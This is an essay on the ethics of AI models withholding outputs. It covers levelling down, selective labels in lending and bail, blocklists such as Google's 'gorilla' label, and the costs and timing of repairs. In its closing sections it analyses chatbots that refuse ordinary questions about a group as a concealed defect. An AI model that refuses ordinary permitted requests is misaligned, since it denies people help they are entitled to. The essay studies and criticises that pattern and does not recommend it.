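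Suppressing outputs is harder to defend if one group loses and nobody gains. One of the abstention rules compared earlier had this effect, because it withheld group A's confident predictions only to make that group's figures match group B's.

This is levelling down, which the philosopher Derek Parfit used to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill, 2008) quotes his argument that, if this view is right, a misfortune that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level must be an improvement in one respect, even though it helps no one. Many people find that implication absurd.

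Critics of fairness research in machine learning similarly complain that fairness methods can equalise error rates by making a model worse for the group it serves best, and that researchers don't do the measurement that would justify the harm. The critics would rather level up by setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group. For example, a hospital could require a screening model to find at least 90% of cancers in each group, and improve the model for any group where it falls short.

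Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down may be better in one respect but worse overall, and they don't have to recommend it. O'Neill considers this reply decisive. Gustafsson (2020) disagrees in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, arguing that on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still leaves the intrinsic badness of inequality with minimal weight.

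O'Neill also thinks inequality is bad mostly because of its effects on how people live together, such as stigma, domination and lost self-respect. In one example, half the people in a society have a welfare of 150 and dominate the other half, who have 100. Moving everyone to 99 would lower everyone's welfare, but it could be better in one way if it ended the domination. If everyone instead fell to 75 and the two halves took turns oppressing each other, O'Neill sees no egalitarian reason to want the change.

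Withholding group A's confident predictions looks more like the fall to 75. Group B's members gain no respect or power from it, and they probably never learn that it happened. The case would be different if people could see the inequality. Suppose a bank gives most of one group an answer at the counter and sends most of another group to a separate desk. Using the separate desk may mark people as suspect, and sending everyone there would remove that stigma, though the first group would wait longer. So a developer who defends levelling down should be able to say whose standing it improves.

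Equal rates can also be the wrong goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists "animalization", which denies a person's human status, as one way of treating people as inferiors. Such treatment is wrong even if everyone receives it equally. A photo app that labelled people of every race as gorillas at the same rate would still need to bring that rate close to zero for everyone.

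### Fairness among almost nobody

Rosenblatt and Witter warn that a model with no limit on abstention can easily score perfectly on most definitions of fairness while giving most people no useful output.

For example, a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. Its model approves the ten most obviously creditworthy people in each group and abstains on everyone else. The approval rate among people who receive a decision is 100% in both groups. If all 20 would have repaid, the model makes no errors and also meets the equalized odds requirement for creditworthy applicants.

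Comparing the groups over all 2,000 applicants doesn't expose the problem either, since the approval rate is then 1% in both. Both rates are too low, and a limit on the gap between groups can't detect that. This is nearly the most extreme form of levelling down, and the natural remedy is a minimum rate for each group.

In their comparison with other fairness methods, Rosenblatt and Witter considered only models that answered at least 75% of cases. A minimum like this rules out the lender's trick, provided it applies within each group and not only overall.

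Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the cases the models answered with the whole population. The features that differed most tended to be protected attributes, such as sex and marital status. Most of these differences were small, but a single coverage figure would not have revealed a large one either. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an institution could feign uncertainty to turn a group away and that auditors can test for this.

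### Outcomes nobody sees

Counting abstentions is easier than finding out whether they were good for people. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to, so if an abstention ends in refusal, the lender can't find out whether the refusal was a mistake.

This is the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal statement in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). Medical researchers have called a closely related problem verification bias since at least 1983. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients they already suspect are ill, nobody knows how many cases they missed among the rest.

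The missing part can be most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, a US online lender, which cover 53,367 loans with a known result and 337,277 rejected applications. About 16% of the borrowers defaulted. The default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 89%, if all of them would have.

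An analyst could narrow that range by looking at borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, but LendingClub recorded amounts differently for the two groups. A rejected application lists the amount requested, while a loan record may list a smaller amount because the credit department reduced it.

Selective labels can make an unfair lender look perfectly fair. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider a lender that wants equal approval rates among people who would repay. If it checks this using only the people it approved, the approval rate is 100% in every group by definition, so the gap is always zero, however many applicants who would have repaid were refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a developer can document a model's accuracy as regulators require and still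 leave out the outcomes that matter most, such as what people who were denied bail would have done.

Lenders often fill the gap by predicting how refused applicants would have behaved, which they call reject inference. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions distort the estimated difference between two groups' repayment rates:

estimated gap = true gap + (*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀)

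Here *r* is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and *e* is the predicted repayment rate among those people minus the true one. Suppose 70% of each group would repay, and the predictions for refused people are 15 points too low in both groups. If the lender refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B, it will estimate repayment rates of 67% and 61%. The six-point gap comes entirely from applying the same prediction error to different shares of each group.

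*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) gives further reason to distrust reject inference. It re-examines an earlier analysis of 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. The paper concludes that the data don't identify the bias the method is supposed to correct. It also cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of positive cases a model finds, collapses.

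A lender can learn more directly about people it would otherwise refuse by accepting some of them. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm that does this by approving more uncertain applicants, and tested it in simulations based on real data.

| Simulated lender | Approval gap among people who would repay | Average balance (starting from 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
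| Three methods that check fairness among approved people | 0.30–0.41 | 1,627–1,630 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The algorithm nearly closed the gap, but the lender's average gain was less than half as large. Results were weaker in simulated school admissions, where the groups' shares of qualified students differed by 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the profit-style baseline. In simulated bail decisions, one of the methods that checked fairness only among accepted people kept exactly its starting balance, apparently because it released nobody. Its accuracy gap across all defendants was the largest of any method.

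Approving applicants whose repayment is uncertain also puts them at risk. In the lending simulation, a borrower who defaults loses a point on a ten-point credit scale, and real borrowers could lose far more. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that testing a policy to learn from it may be infeasible where the consequences are serious.

Expert opinion is an alternative in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it scores the model against experts' judgements of what would have happened, which the paper calls imperfect guesses. If the experts share a bias with the doctors who made the original decisions, the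 evaluation will repeat it.

None of these methods is certain to recover the missing outcomes. An institution that refuses people after an abstention should therefore publish a range for its accuracy in each group, and state the assumptions that narrow that range, instead of publishing a single figure based on the people it accepted.

### Tasks that need no repair

Some suppressed outputs had no correct version. If nobody can tell from a photo whether a stranger is a philanthropist, a developer who deletes that label leaves no defect to fix, even though the errors would return if the label were restored.

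But claiming that no model can do a task is also a convenient excuse, so the developer should have to support the claim. One can check whether any other system does the task well for every group, as the best face-recognition systems did in the US government's tests.

Another check is whether the developer applies its reason for removing a label consistently. If a label is invalid because appearance can't establish it, the developer should withdraw it for every customer and drop other labels with the same flaw. Google's image service failed this check when it removed gender labels but kept estimating emotions.

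### What silence costs

The best argument for suppressing an output without repairing the model is that some errors are far worse than no answer. Chow's rule applies this reasoning to individual inputs, and the same reasoning works for suppressing a whole label.

Suppose a photo app labels a million photos "gorilla" each month, and 999,000 of them show gorillas while 1,000 show people. The company could keep the label, block it, or show it only above a higher confidence threshold. The higher threshold would prevent 900 of the insulting labels but also remove 10% of the correct ones.

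| Option | Insults per month | Correct labels lost per month | Best choice if one insult is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | 1,000 | 0 | Fewer than 111 missing labels |
| Use a higher threshold | 100 | 99,900 | 111 to 8,991 missing labels |
| Block the label | 0 | 999,000 | More than 8,991 missing labels |

The higher threshold gives up 99,900 labels to prevent 900 insults, or 111 labels per insult. Blocking the label then gives up another 899,100 to prevent the last 100 insults, or 8,991 per insult.

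A ratio above 8,991 is plausible, because most failed searches for a gorilla waste a few seconds, while being called one by a product used by millions is a serious and public humiliation. A company that accepts a ratio that high should block the label even if it doesn't know how to repair the model. The case for blocking is even stronger just after a company discovers an error, when nobody knows how common it is.

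The calculation adds up losses that fall on different people, and its result depends on who chooses the ratio. A company suffers bad publicity when its chatbot says something offensive, but it may hear nothing from a user who asked a reasonable question and gave up. Kireyev found that refusals can put users off, but a company that counts mainly its own losses will probably still suppress more outputs than its users would choose.

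Each word added to a blocklist needs its own comparison of the errors it prevents and the correct labels it removes. If the model confuses people with gorillas but never with baboons, blocking "baboon" removes correct labels and prevents no errors. A blocklist can also miss errors, as when a company blocks "gorilla" and the same confusion leads the model to label a person "animal". A narrow blocklist is no better than a broad one if it covers only the word that made the news, and a single blocklist can both remove correct labels and miss errors.

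### A date for the repair

Even if suppressing an output is right today, it may be wrong as a permanent policy. Suppose the company decides that one insult is as bad as 10,000 missing labels. Suppose also that a repair would cut insults from 1,000 a month to 10 without affecting the correct labels.

| Option | Monthly loss, measured in missing labels |
|---|---|
| Keep the label, no repair | 10,000,000 |
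| Block the label, no repair | 999,000 |
| Repair the model and restore the label | 100,000 |

The company should block the label at once, but its users then lose the equivalent of 899,000 labels every month until it makes the repair. If the effort of making the repair is equivalent to losing 10 million labels, the repair makes up for that effort in just over 11 months.

The answer changes if an insult is as bad as a million missing labels. Even the repaired model would then cause a monthly loss of 10 million, about ten times the loss from the block, so the block should stay. A company that believes this should say the block is permanent and state the error rate at which it would reconsider.

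Otherwise, a promised repair needs a date, because nobody can show that an undated promise has failed. The date can be the day on which the company will measure the error rate for each group without the suppression and publish the result. It doesn't have to be a deadline for success, which research can't guarantee. If the repair has failed by then, the company has to extend the suppression openly or give up on the task.

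### Four cases

The answers to the six questions can't be added up into a score. If a model shouldn't do the task at all, the developer doesn't need a plan to repair it. If the task is worth doing and the error would return once the suppression was lifted, the suppression is a stopgap at best, and the developer should give people figures for each group and a date for the repair. Otherwise the developer is concealing a defect, whether or not it intends to.

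| | Deleted "gorilla" label | Retired emotion classifier | Loan model that defers to staff | Chatbot that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the error return? | Outsiders can't tell | Yes | Yes, by design | Often |
| Is each group better off? | Black users avoid an insult, but people looking for primates lose out | Probably, if blind users keep an alternative | Only if staff do better than the model on each group's withheld cases | Yes for abusive requests, no for ordinary ones |
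| Are there figures by group? | Errors by skin tone would show whether the block is still needed | Not needed once nobody gets the output | Essential, along with waiting times | Essential, but many audits discard refusals |
| Should a model do the task? | Yes | Not if it claims to read feelings | Yes, with human review | Not for abuse |
| Is the silence wider or narrower than the fault? | Wider for other primates, narrower for other insulting labels | Wider, since Microsoft also removed visible features such as beards | Narrower, since confident errors get through | Wider if it covers ordinary questions about a group |
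| Is there a dated plan? | None reported | Not needed | Needed if better data or recalibration would help | Needed for ordinary requests |
| Verdict | A good stopgap in 2015, but a doubtful one by 2023 | A justified retirement | Depends on the group figures | Justified for abuse, a concealed defect otherwise |

The verdict on the gorilla label is the most open to dispute. Google could argue that no realistic repair would justify restoring the label, so blocking it permanently is a reasonable precaution. But outsiders can't check whether Google delivered the better recognition it promised in 2015. Google could settle the dispute by publishing how often the unblocked model confuses people with primates, for each skin tone.

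The same loan model's abstentions could be a repair at one bank and a concealed defect at another. At the first bank, staff might decide the withheld cases within two days, and more accurately than the model for every group. The second bank might leave those applicants waiting for months and then refuse most of them, so it would never learn how many of the people it refused would have repaid. If the two banks' applicants were alike, the model's selective accuracy would be identical at both.

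A chatbot's overall refusal rate for a group mixes justified refusals with harmful ones, so a developer has to separate abusive prompts from ordinary ones before comparing groups. People should check this sorting, because a filter that misclassifies ordinary questions about a group as abuse would make the unequal refusals look justified.
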